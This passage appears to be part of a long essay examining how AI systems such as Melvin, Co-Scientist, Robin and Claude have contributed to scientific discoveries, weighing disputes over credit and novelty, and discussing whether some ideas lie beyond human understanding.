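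A problem that resists the known methods would be a harder test. One candidate is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Researchers have proved that several standard techniques cannot settle it. Lance Fortnow wrote in a reply to a reader on Computational Complexity that he expects any proof to be surprising "because the usual tools won't work".

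## What AI has found in the laboratory sciences

Unlike a theorem, which needs only a proof, a claim about a drug or a microbe has to be tested by experiment. AI systems have proposed ideas in physics, medicine and microbiology that passed at least a first test. In several of these cases, much of the idea had already been published, so the idea's history matters as much as the result.

### Quantum experiments from a random search

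In some areas of physics, a computer can calculate what an experiment will do before anyone builds it. In quantum optics, for example, physicists send photons (particles of light) through crystals, mirrors and other parts to produce entangled states, in which separate photons are linked in ways that classical physics can't explain. Even experts find it hard to work out which arrangement of parts will produce a given state. Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, doubted that human intuition was the best way to find the right arrangement, and wrote a program called Melvin to search for it instead.

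Melvin, which is not a language model, arranges optical parts at random and calculates the resulting state. It reports the design if the state has the required properties and otherwise starts again. It also saves useful groups of parts and treats each group as a single new part. Suppose there are 30 kinds of part and a design needs 12 of them in the right order. There are 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, possible designs. If Melvin has already saved six of the 12 as one block, it has to choose only seven parts from 31 kinds. That leaves 31⁷, or about 3 × 10¹⁰, possible designs, roughly 20 million times fewer.

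The program Melvin found the first way to produce one type of entangled state, and its designs used techniques that Mario Krenn and colleagues called "highly unfamiliar, but perfectly conceivable". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, includes Krenn's account of one result that he had thought was impossible. He traced the trick behind it to an experiment from the early 1990s by Leonard Mandel's group, which overlapped the photon paths from two crystals so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon came from. Melvin had not been given information about that experiment. It arrived at the same trick by chance and used it for a new purpose, and Krenn recognised the connection.

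He and his colleagues then found a link to graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Each photon path becomes a point, and each crystal, which emits photons in pairs, becomes a line between two points. Experimenters keep only the runs in which one photon arrives in every path. With four paths, *A* to *D*, and crystals joining *AB*, *CD*, *AC* and *BD*, this can happen if crystals *AB* and *CD* each emit a pair, or if *AC* and *BD* do. If nothing reveals which two crystals fired, the photons can be in a combination of both possibilities, which is an entangled state.

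Physicists disagree about whether to stress Melvin's speed or the insight it led to. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), a textbook, describes the program as "heavily based on random search". *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), a review that Krenn co-wrote, emphasises that people can often interpret its designs and have drawn new concepts from them. Both descriptions fit the history. People studied a working arrangement that Melvin had found and figured out why it worked. They then used the resulting graph description to build a faster successor, Theseus, which improves a design by gradual adjustments instead of guessing at random.

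By 2022, according to the textbook, this approach had led to a dozen new experiments in laboratories around the world. A mostly random search could succeed because Melvin rejected bad designs by calculation, using almost no resources. Biologists rarely have an equally reliable calculation.

### How Google's Co-Scientist ranks ideas

Without such a calculation, a system needs another way to choose among its ideas. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents built on the company's Gemini models, uses a tournament. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain that a scientist first states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists. Another reviews the hypotheses for mistakes and novelty. A ranking agent then compares them in pairs, and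 another agent improves the leading ones by combining them, simplifying them or looking for analogies. The new versions enter the tournament, along with a summary of recurring criticisms.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two hypotheses have ratings *A* and *B*, the first has an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent has a 76% chance of winning. A hypothesis gains points when it wins, and more when it beats a highly rated opponent. Across 203 research goals, the best ratings rose as the system ran longer.

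But the referee is a language model, so a rising rating shows only that a language model is judging the ideas more favorably. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, says that such tournaments amount to "one model grading another" and that laboratory checks of AI-generated ideas are rare. In the study by Bao and colleagues, general-purpose models judged hypotheses poorly.

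Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals, with 1 as the best. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

### An answer that a London laboratory already had

A stronger test used a question whose answer was known but unpublished. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI can build its own protein shell, but to get into a new cell it needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs are found in quite different species.

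The London researchers had found out how cf-PICIs spread, but had not yet published their findings. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked it to explain the spread. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages, which matched the laboratory's main finding.

The system could not have copied a published answer, but critics objected that key pieces of the answer were already in print. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper showing that cf-PICIs spread by taking phage tails. Anyone who had read it needed only to suppose that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. Swanson made the same kind of inference about fish oil, but in this case the experiments supporting it had already been done.

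The researchers also knew that their question had an answer and which background was relevant, whereas a scientist facing an open problem knows neither. One success doesn't show how often the system would succeed. To estimate that, laboratories would have to test the system on many unpublished findings and report every result, including failures.

### Drugs tested on cells

Gottweis and colleagues also used Co-Scientist to look for new uses for existing drugs, giving it 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which make 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists chose five drugs from its top 30 suggestions, and three of them worked against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. But researchers already had some evidence for these. One, binimetinib, had been tested in a small trial in leukaemia patients, with limited benefit.

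The researchers then asked for candidates that no one had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three for testing, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table gives the concentration, in nanomoles per litre, that halved the growth of each type of cell.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed to halve growth |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia, for comparison) | 180 |
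| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

A useful drug should harm leukaemia cells at doses that spare other cells. Gottweis and colleagues stress the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the comparison cells. However, two of the four leukaemia types needed more of the drug than the comparison cells, so KIRA6 looks promising for at most some forms of the disease. The idea was also only partly new. Researchers had already explored blocking the same protein in this leukaemia, though not with KIRA6, and Co-Scientist rated its suggestion as moderately novel.

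Its results for drug combinations were also mixed. Of seven combinations, two were more effective than expected from the separate drugs in both types of cell tested, and one was no more effective than expected in either. In a separate project on liver scarring, it suggested three targets, and drugs that act on two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. One of those drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment.

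Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, automated more of the process. Its developers asked it for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people. Cells behind the retina normally engulf waste from the light-sensitive cells. According to *Robin* (2025), the system proposed using ROCK inhibitors, drugs that block a particular enzyme, to help them do this. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and chose what to test next. The most effective compound was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

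Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Robin's developers say Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on waste removal, and that the idea combined insights already in the literature. They acknowledge that Robin's data analysis relied heavily on instructions written by experts.

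The argument for ripasudil is that the drug makes the cells engulf more, and that engulfing more protects sight. Robin's experiments support the first claim but did not test the second. Fish oil reached trials in patients, but its value is still uncertain.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026 a dispute arose over who had made a discovery in the DNA of phages, and how. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, selected some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to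 20.

Ordinary search programs sort DNA by features that someone has chosen in advance, so they miss anything unexpected. The agents in this search had instructions to look for unknown genes beside the enzymes, with no mention of repeated DNA, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. One agent loaded a stretch of DNA as plain text and noticed a short sequence that repeated at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and compared the pattern with known systems. The pattern is similar to that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing, but the gaps are 120 to 220 DNA letters long instead of about 30.

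Part of this was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme in a giant phage and a noncoding region of DNA next to it. Anthropic claims to be the first to notice the repeats, connect them with a neighbouring gene and propose that all three parts form one system, which it calls ART.

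Anthropic's scientists then found that the repeats produce a series of short RNA molecules. NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages* quotes the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang calling the finding "genuinely intriguing". But nobody has shown what the system does, or even that the enzyme is active.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his unpublished doctoral research described essentially the same thing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first saw the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules more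 than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them.

Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, so Anthropic has the better claim, since Mestre calls his work unpublished. Dated drafts could show that he found the system first. In Boden's terms, the system would then not have been historically new when Claude found it, but it could still have been new to Claude. Neither the publication date nor the dates on the drafts would show whether the agents found it independently, which is what matters for judging their ability.

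Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests that information about it may have been in the model's training data. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company implied. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes most of the preprint's authors are senior molecular biologists. They would have had a good idea of which enzymes were worth searching.

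In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues answer part of this with transcripts that they say show Claude recognising the repeats from the DNA itself. They link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This supports Anthropic's account of the crucial step, but transcripts can't show what the model had learned in training or why people chose that family of enzymes. A better test would be to repeat the search with the same instructions, using a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts. If that model also picked out ART, the result could be explained without a leak.

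People could probably have made this connection themselves, whoever deserves the credit for it. Mestre says he has worked with Anthropic's models for about three years, so if his dates are right, he first noticed the enzymes before he began using the models.

### Research that needs no laboratory

If slow experiments were the only obstacle, AI agents should do well at research that runs entirely on computers, as most AI research does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a major AI conference. As in the London case, the agents could not look up the answers. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who wrote the two papers graded their work.

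The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Co-Scientist only had to propose a hypothesis for a question that specialists had carefully framed, whereas these agents also had to decide which experiments would answer the question and what the results meant.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The graders may also have favoured answers similar to their own, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study did. Even so, the failure suggests that faster experiments alone would not make agents good researchers.

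### What slow tests cost

Slow tests limit how often a system can learn from its mistakes. AlphaEvolve goes through tens of thousands of rounds, each building on the last. At one minute per round, 20,000 rounds would take two weeks. At one week per round, a fairly quick pace for an experiment with living cells, they would take 385 years. A laboratory can test many ideas at once, but each round still has to wait for the results of the one before it.

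Experiments are also less conclusive than proofs. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish can fail in patients because too little of it reaches the tumour or because it harms other organs. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that Co-Scientist has little access to negative results, so it may suggest ideas that laboratories have already tried without success.

When tests are slow, choosing better ideas saves more time than having ideas faster. Suppose that researchers need two months to think of a candidate and four months to test it, and that one candidate in ten works. They would need ten attempts on average, which would take 60 months if done one after another. An AI system that reduced the thinking to two days would cut this to about 41 months. A system that still took two months to think of each candidate, but whose candidates worked one time in four, would cut it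 to 24 months. If each test were a three-year clinical trial, the first system would save only about 5% of the time, while the second would still save 60%. A model that could predict experimental results would help for the same reason.

Biology has some quick tests. Designers of protein drugs often start by looking for a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, and a laboratory can check many designs at once. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that across 15 targets, over 20% of the designs by two Claude models worked. With a 20% success rate, 20 independent designs would have a 99% chance of including at least one that worked. But the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%, and sticking to a target is only the first requirement for a drug.

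Robots could speed up some of the other work. Anthropic is investing in equipment that would let its agents operate laboratory devices safely. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots still aren't close to doing the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student manages almost by instinct.

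## What it means that humans cannot see a connection

Will Sawin improved on the unit distance proof within days, showing that people could understand a connection they had missed for 80 years. A claim that humans "cannot" see a connection may mean only that nobody is in a position to think of it, that there is too much to read, that people don't perceive the signal, or that the connection involves too many variables to hold in mind at once. Each obstacle requires a different test and remedy. None of them is cognitive closure, the supposed inability of a kind of mind to grasp certain concepts at all.

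### Nobody is in a position to think of it

People tend to have ideas close to what they already work on, so even a fairly simple idea can occur to nobody. The test is whether a specialist can judge the idea and work on it after hearing it in a sentence or two. If so, the idea had low cognitive availability, meaning that existing researchers were unlikely to think of it but were able to understand it. The unit distance proof passes this test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which separates several meanings of "alien" in writing about AI, notes that people can evaluate even an "alien" hypothesis once someone has formulated it.

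Artiles and colleagues tried to measure availability in their search for overlooked combinations of 273 recurring ideas, or "idea atoms". To find the atoms, they had a language model summarise the methods in conference papers from 2017 to 2025 and split them into short statements, 82,255 in all. A clustering program then grouped statements with similar meanings. One atom is the reversal curse, models' difficulty with facts learned in one direction, and another is representing computer code as a graph. Papers contain 3.38 atoms on average, so the researchers studied sets of three, of which there are

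273 × 272 × 271 / 6 = 3,353,896.

Only 50,036 of these triples, or 1.5%, had appeared together in a paper. For another 2,636,735, at least one author had used all three ideas, but never in the same paper. For the remaining 667,125, about a fifth, no single author had used all three ideas in published work. Anyone who thought of one of those would have needed a colleague or reading outside their own research.

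Most triples are unavailable or untried because they make no sense, so the method also needs a measure of how well the ideas fit together. A small model, built like a language model but with atoms in place of words, learned which atoms occur together. Its coherence score for atoms *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ is

*C* = [log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂ given *a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₃ given *a*₁ and *a*₂)] / 3.

If the three probabilities are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −2.6. If they are 0.02, 0.001 and 0.002, it is −5.7. A higher score means the combination looks more like a published paper, which doesn't guarantee that it is a good idea.

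To measure availability, a second model turns each author's past atoms into one vector and the candidate triple into another. The researchers hid a few of each author's atoms and trained the model to match them to the rest of that author's work. They compared each triple with 39,791 authors and took the median similarity of the ten closest. Using only the closest author would have been misleading, because the most versatile author had used 145 of the 273 atoms and could have made almost any triple seem available.

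The final ranking puts both scores on a common scale, measured in standard deviations from the average. If *z*_C is the standardised coherence and *z*_U the standardised *un*availability, then

*F* = (1 − *β*)*z*_C + *βz*_U.

With *β* = 0 the formula ranks the most ordinary combinations highest, and with *β* = 1 it ranks the least available ones highest, however absurd. Artiles and colleagues chose 0.7. At that setting, a triple one standard deviation above average for coherence and two above for unavailability scores 1.7, while a triple three above for coherence and average for unavailability scores 0.9.

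One of the 300 winning triples combined formal grammars, tests of whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, and training a model on its own checked output. Claude used it to propose training models on problems generated from a grammar, so that a program can check every answer. A researcher in the field could easily follow this proposal.

### What the 2025 papers can and cannot confirm

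The version of the system built from papers published before 2025 had 191 atoms and 1,143,135 triples. The 2025 papers with exactly three of these atoms contained 2,424 different triples. Of these, 1,411 were strictly novel, meaning their three atoms had never appeared together in an earlier paper. The table shows how many of each were among the system's top 10,000. About 21 of the 2,424 and 12 of the 1,411 would have been included in 10,000 triples chosen at random.

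| Weight on unavailability (*β*) | All 2025 triples found | Compared with chance | Strictly novel ones found | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.35 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.24 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |

The figure of 35.9 comes from coherence alone. It shows that next year's research looks much like last year's, since 733 of the 762 triples had already appeared together in an earlier paper. The figure of 3.24 is more relevant to discovery, because it shows that the scores can be used to predict some new combinations, though the system missed 97% of them. The researchers also tried eleven weights, so the best result may slightly overstate the system's performance.

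At 0.7, the weight that Artiles and colleagues used to generate their own ideas, the system found only ten of the 2,424 triples, half as many as expected by chance. This could be because the availability score works, since ideas that nobody is in a position to have should not appear in next year's papers, or because the ideas are bad. Somebody has to try the ideas to find out which, because both explanations predict the same forecasting result.

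Some separate evidence supports the availability score. The researchers took 2,779 people who first appeared in their collection in 2025 and, for each, picked three ideas that the person had used but never combined. Given the rest of a person's work, the model ranked that person's triple above another newcomer's 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signal is real but weak, partly because publications omit what people read and what they tried without success.

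The evidence that the ideas are good is weaker. Human raters gave ten of them the same average score as ten combinations that Claude had chosen, and both sets scored slightly higher than random combinations. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that funded the work, and that company sells tools for finding research ideas.

### There is too much to read

In other cases, a person would notice the connection immediately if they looked in the right place. To test for this, one can give a person only the relevant material and see whether they notice it. In Claude's search for unusual enzymes, for example, the repeated DNA was visible in plain text, but one person would need about ten working years to examine the 200,000 enzymes that the agents covered, at six minutes each.

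Keeping up with even one field is hard. Of the papers that Artiles and colleagues collected, 7,920 appeared in 2025. Reading one an hour, for 40 hours a week and 48 weeks a year, would take just over four years, and four more years of papers would come out in that time. Skimming each in 15 minutes would still take a year and leave no time for research. This field is unusually busy, but Uzzi and colleagues counted 1.4 million articles a year across 251 fields. That is an average of about 5,600 per field, which would take nearly three years to read at one an hour.

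Dividing the reading among colleagues helps less than one might expect, because someone has to know both papers to see a connection between them. If ten people each read a different tenth of the 7,920 papers, only about 10% of the roughly 31 million possible pairs will have been read by the same person.

A better plan would be to sort the papers into ten piles and give each person a different pair of piles. This takes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 people, each of whom reads 1,584 papers in about ten months. At least one person then reads both papers in every pair. For connections that need three papers, each person would read three piles, which takes 120 people and about 15 months. A rich institution could afford that, but its readers would still have to remember the papers and notice the connection.

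Whether people can cover a large volume of literature therefore depends on money and organisation. Volume also explains less about why people miss connections than is sometimes assumed. Swanson's argument about fish oil drew on 59 articles, which anyone could have read in under two weeks, but it was hard to know which 59 to read.

### People do not perceive the signal

Sometimes people cannot see a connection even when they look directly at the evidence for it. The best-known examples come from medical images and involve image-recognition networks rather than language models. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the retina from 284,335 patients. The networks could tell the sex of new patients with an AUC of 0.97 in two separate groups. This means that if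 we pick a man and a woman at random, the network rates the man as more likely to be male 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks also estimated age to within about three years.

Ophthalmologists cannot tell sex from these photographs any better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). But the comparison is unequal, because doctors already know a patient's sex and have no reason to learn to guess it, while the network trained on almost 1.8 million labelled photographs. A person who studied each photograph for five seconds would need about 15 months of full-time work to get through them all.

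Networks trained on few photographs are not very good either. Delavari and colleagues list several that were trained on 1,700 to 3,300 photographs and had AUCs from 0.60 to 0.75. A fair test of human perception would give people thousands of labelled examples and tell them after each guess whether they were right.

Later studies confirmed that the signal exists, though often with lower scores. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the original result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, but their network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) studied a more mixed group of patients in *Assessment of patient specific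 information in the wild* and reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans.

Researchers have also worked out part of what the networks may be using. Poplin and colleagues found that the areas that most influenced the prediction were mainly in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas look greener and bluer in photographs, their optic discs are more oval, and one artery runs closer to the centre of vision. A simple formula based on such measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults, which shows that people can measure some of what they had failed to see. The studies involved different people, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.97 doesn't show exactly how much remains unexplained.

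This suggests testing every connection of this kind by converting the signal into a number or an enhanced picture and seeing whether people can then use it. Reading a patient's sex from a retina is of little use, since it is already in the patient's notes, but the same approach could lead to a useful connection. Delavari and colleagues trained networks to tell the sex of people with diabetic eye disease. The networks relied on the central retina in women, and on the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. The disease may therefore develop differently in the two sexes, which doctors could check against patients' records. The maps behind this finding show only which regions the networks used, so they can't establish what the networks detected there.

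### Race in X-rays

A more troubling case is still unexplained. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a social category that doctors did not think was visible in a scan. The AUCs for chest X-rays were between 0.91 and 0.99, including tests on data from other hospitals. They were between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

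The researchers tested the obvious explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-ray, such as dense bone, made little difference. The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. They even worked on images so heavily filtered that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

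Disease may still account for some of the signal, because the AUC dropped to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on data with the same mix of diseases in each group. Gichoya and colleagues also did not test radiologists on the task. They report a widespread belief that it is almost impossible, which is weaker evidence than radiologists failing a test.

The result does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could tell age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race poorly, apparently by relying on other characteristics that differ between groups. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Until someone finds out what the X-ray networks respond to, no one can show it to a radiologist.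 Gichoya and colleagues warn that a diagnostic model could meanwhile treat patients differently by race without its users noticing.

### Too many variables to hold at once

People may see every part of a relation and still be unable to grasp how the parts work together. Suppose fertiliser increases a crop's yield more on watered fields than on dry ones. This is an interaction between two variables. If the effect of watering also depends on the soil, there are three variables, and if the effect of the soil depends on the seed, there are four. With two options for each variable, a farmer has to compare 16 yields to understand the four-way interaction, and 32 to understand a five-way one.

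In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues showed people bar graphs of interactions between variables and asked them to complete sentences describing the interactions. The participants, who were used to interpreting such data, were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. The researchers concluded that people can process interactions between about four variables at most.

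The participants had the graphs in front of them throughout, so a diagram that merely displays the data does not remove the limit. But Halford and his colleagues had deliberately chosen a task that is hard to break into smaller parts. Outside the laboratory, people can often do exactly that, or replace several variables with one. Whether water flows smoothly through a pipe depends on its density, its speed, its viscosity and the width of the pipe. Engineers combine all four in the Reynolds number,

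density × speed × width / viscosity,

and expect smooth flow below about 2,000 and turbulence above about 4,000. They can then think about one variable instead of four. Halford's theory calls this chunking and says that it has a price, because someone who thinks only of the combined number loses sight of how its parts relate to each other.

Good notation can also help people grasp relations among more than four variables. For example, a light might have five switches and be on whenever an odd number of them are up. The effect of each switch depends on the other four, so this is a five-way interaction, but the rule fits in a sentence. Most relations between five switches and a light have no rule that short, because there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign "on" or "off" to the 32 switch settings, and far fewer short sentences. A person could still use a table to look up whether the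 light is on for any setting, without grasping the relation as a whole.

We can test whether a connection is too complex for people to hold in mind by giving them pencil, paper and plenty of time. If they can check every step but could not have predicted the result, the connection was too complex. In quantum optics, for example, Mario Krenn and his colleagues drew graphs that let people read off combinations of photons that even experts had struggled to predict, but only after the program Melvin had produced an arrangement worth explaining.

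Computers are not limited to four variables, but they need more data for each variable added. If each variable has two options and an estimate needs 100 observations for every combination, five variables require 3,200 observations and ten require 102,400. Neither a computer nor a doctor can therefore find a ten-way interaction in a study of a few hundred patients.

### More time, more people or a better mind

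In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance is far better than that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better. A machine needs only speed or numbers to find a connection that humans would find with enough extra time or people.

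| Obstacle | Would more time help one person? | Would more people help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in a position to think of it | Yes, if they use it to study other fields | Yes, if they have different backgrounds |
| Too much to read | Yes | Yes, if their reading overlaps |
| The signal is not perceived | Perhaps, with labelled examples | Only if someone finds a way to measure it |
| Too many variables | Yes, if the problem splits into steps | Not much, unless someone can divide the problem |

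Adding people helps least when the problem is too many variables. A hundred people who can each grasp a four-way interaction do not jointly grasp a five-way one. But they can try a hundred different notations, and everyone benefits if one works. More people looking at the same retina would also have seen nothing, but a larger research community is more likely to include someone who builds a better instrument.

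Claude's enzyme search is a clear case of speed and numbers. The Riemann proof is harder to classify, because a long search and unusually good judgement could both have contributed. Bostrom illustrates differences in quality by comparing people with other animals. Nobody expects a million chimpanzees to discover the Reynolds number, even in a million years. To show that a machine surpassed us in the same way, we would have to find a connection that people still could not use after someone had stated it, collected the evidence, measured the signal and found the best available notation.

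## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

To find out whether an idea is beyond people, we first have to decide what understanding it would involve. It could mean trusting a check, following each step, explaining why something is true, or using the idea elsewhere. A small theorem shows the difference. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*².

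The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². Anyone can accept this by trusting a proof checker, but following the proof takes some algebra. Adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)², so if the rule holds for one number, it holds for the next. A square of dots shows why the rule works, because each new odd number of dots fits along two sides as an L-shaped border and makes the next larger square. Someone who understands this can extend the idea to a cube by adding layers of blocks to three adjoining faces. Starting from 1 block, the layers need 7, 19 and 37 more, for a total of 4³, or 64.

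Mathematicians used to get both certainty and insight from reading a proof, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs for providing both. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alex Kontorovich says that anyone who has worked through every line of a paper should deeply understand why the result is true. He believed the Riemann proof because a computer had checked it, but said he did not understand it yet. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the number theorist Frank Calegari says that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

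### The argument for cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the idea of cognitive closure in a 1989 article on consciousness. A type of mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that theory. Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor had already argued that human thought has limits of this kind. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every other evolved mind can form some concepts but not others.
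2. The human mind also evolved.
3. So there are probably concepts that the human mind cannot form.
4. Nothing guarantees that we can describe the whole world without those concepts.
5. So some truths are probably closed to us.

Chomsky's example for the first premise is a rat in a maze. A rat can learn many routes, but no amount of training will teach it to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. It can see the junctions, but it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky calls the questions our minds are equipped to solve "problems" and the rest "mysteries".

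Chomsky and Fodor also have a reason to expect limits in any mind that learns. Most people who see the numbers 2, 4 and 8 expect 16 next, but the formula *n*² − *n* + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8, followed by 14. Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of observations, and a mind that took all those rules equally seriously would never learn anything. A mind that learns therefore has to favour some rules, and the true one may not be among them.

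This shows that every mind has biases, but a bias is weaker than closure. Few people would think of the formula that gives 14, yet anyone who knows some algebra can use it once they see it. To establish closure, Fodor and Chomsky would have to show that people cannot understand some ideas even after someone has suggested them.

McGinn's own example is the link between the brain and consciousness. We know our experiences through introspection, which reveals nothing about the brain, and we study the brain with our senses, which reveal nothing about experience. He argues that concepts from either source will never lead us to the property that connects the brain to consciousness. Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. That difference is encouraging, but being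 able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we could understand the answer.

The step from other animals to people is the weakest part of the argument, because people can write down their results, invent notation and learn from people who died a century ago, and rats can't do any of these things. The fourth premise is reasonable, but it shows only that some truths may be beyond human understanding. The argument makes this plausible without identifying any such truth.

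### Universal explainers and extended minds

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. His argument draws on the theory of computation. A person with enough paper and time can run any computer program by hand. If thinking is a form of computation, any other mind differs from ours only in speed and memory, and we can increase both with tools.

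The obvious objection is that a person can carry out a program without understanding it. A clerk could apply the rules of Lean's kernel to every line of a proof and learn only that the proof is valid. Deutsch would reply that people also guess at explanations and criticise them, and that he sees no reason why this process should stop at some boundary. But the theory of computation does not establish that people will eventually guess correctly, so that part of his argument is still a conjecture, though the history of science offers some support for it.

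In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry distinguish between what an unaided mind can grasp and what people can represent with the help of mathematics, instruments and each other. Nobody can picture a particle that has no definite position, but physicists can write equations for one and predict what it will do. A limit on what people can imagine therefore doesn't imply an equal limit on science.

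Someone who believes in closure could answer that the physicists have only learned to use the equations and don't know why they are true. Here the disagreement is about which kind of understanding matters. Vlerick and Boudry also don't show that tools could let us understand everything, since a telescope lets us see much farther without making everything visible.

The record so far doesn't settle whether some ideas are beyond human understanding. A result that nobody can explain today might be explained later. Past successes don't show that people can understand every truth either, because until recently the only ideas we could count were those that people had formed. AI systems make a new kind of evidence possible, because a machine can now produce a result that people then try to understand.

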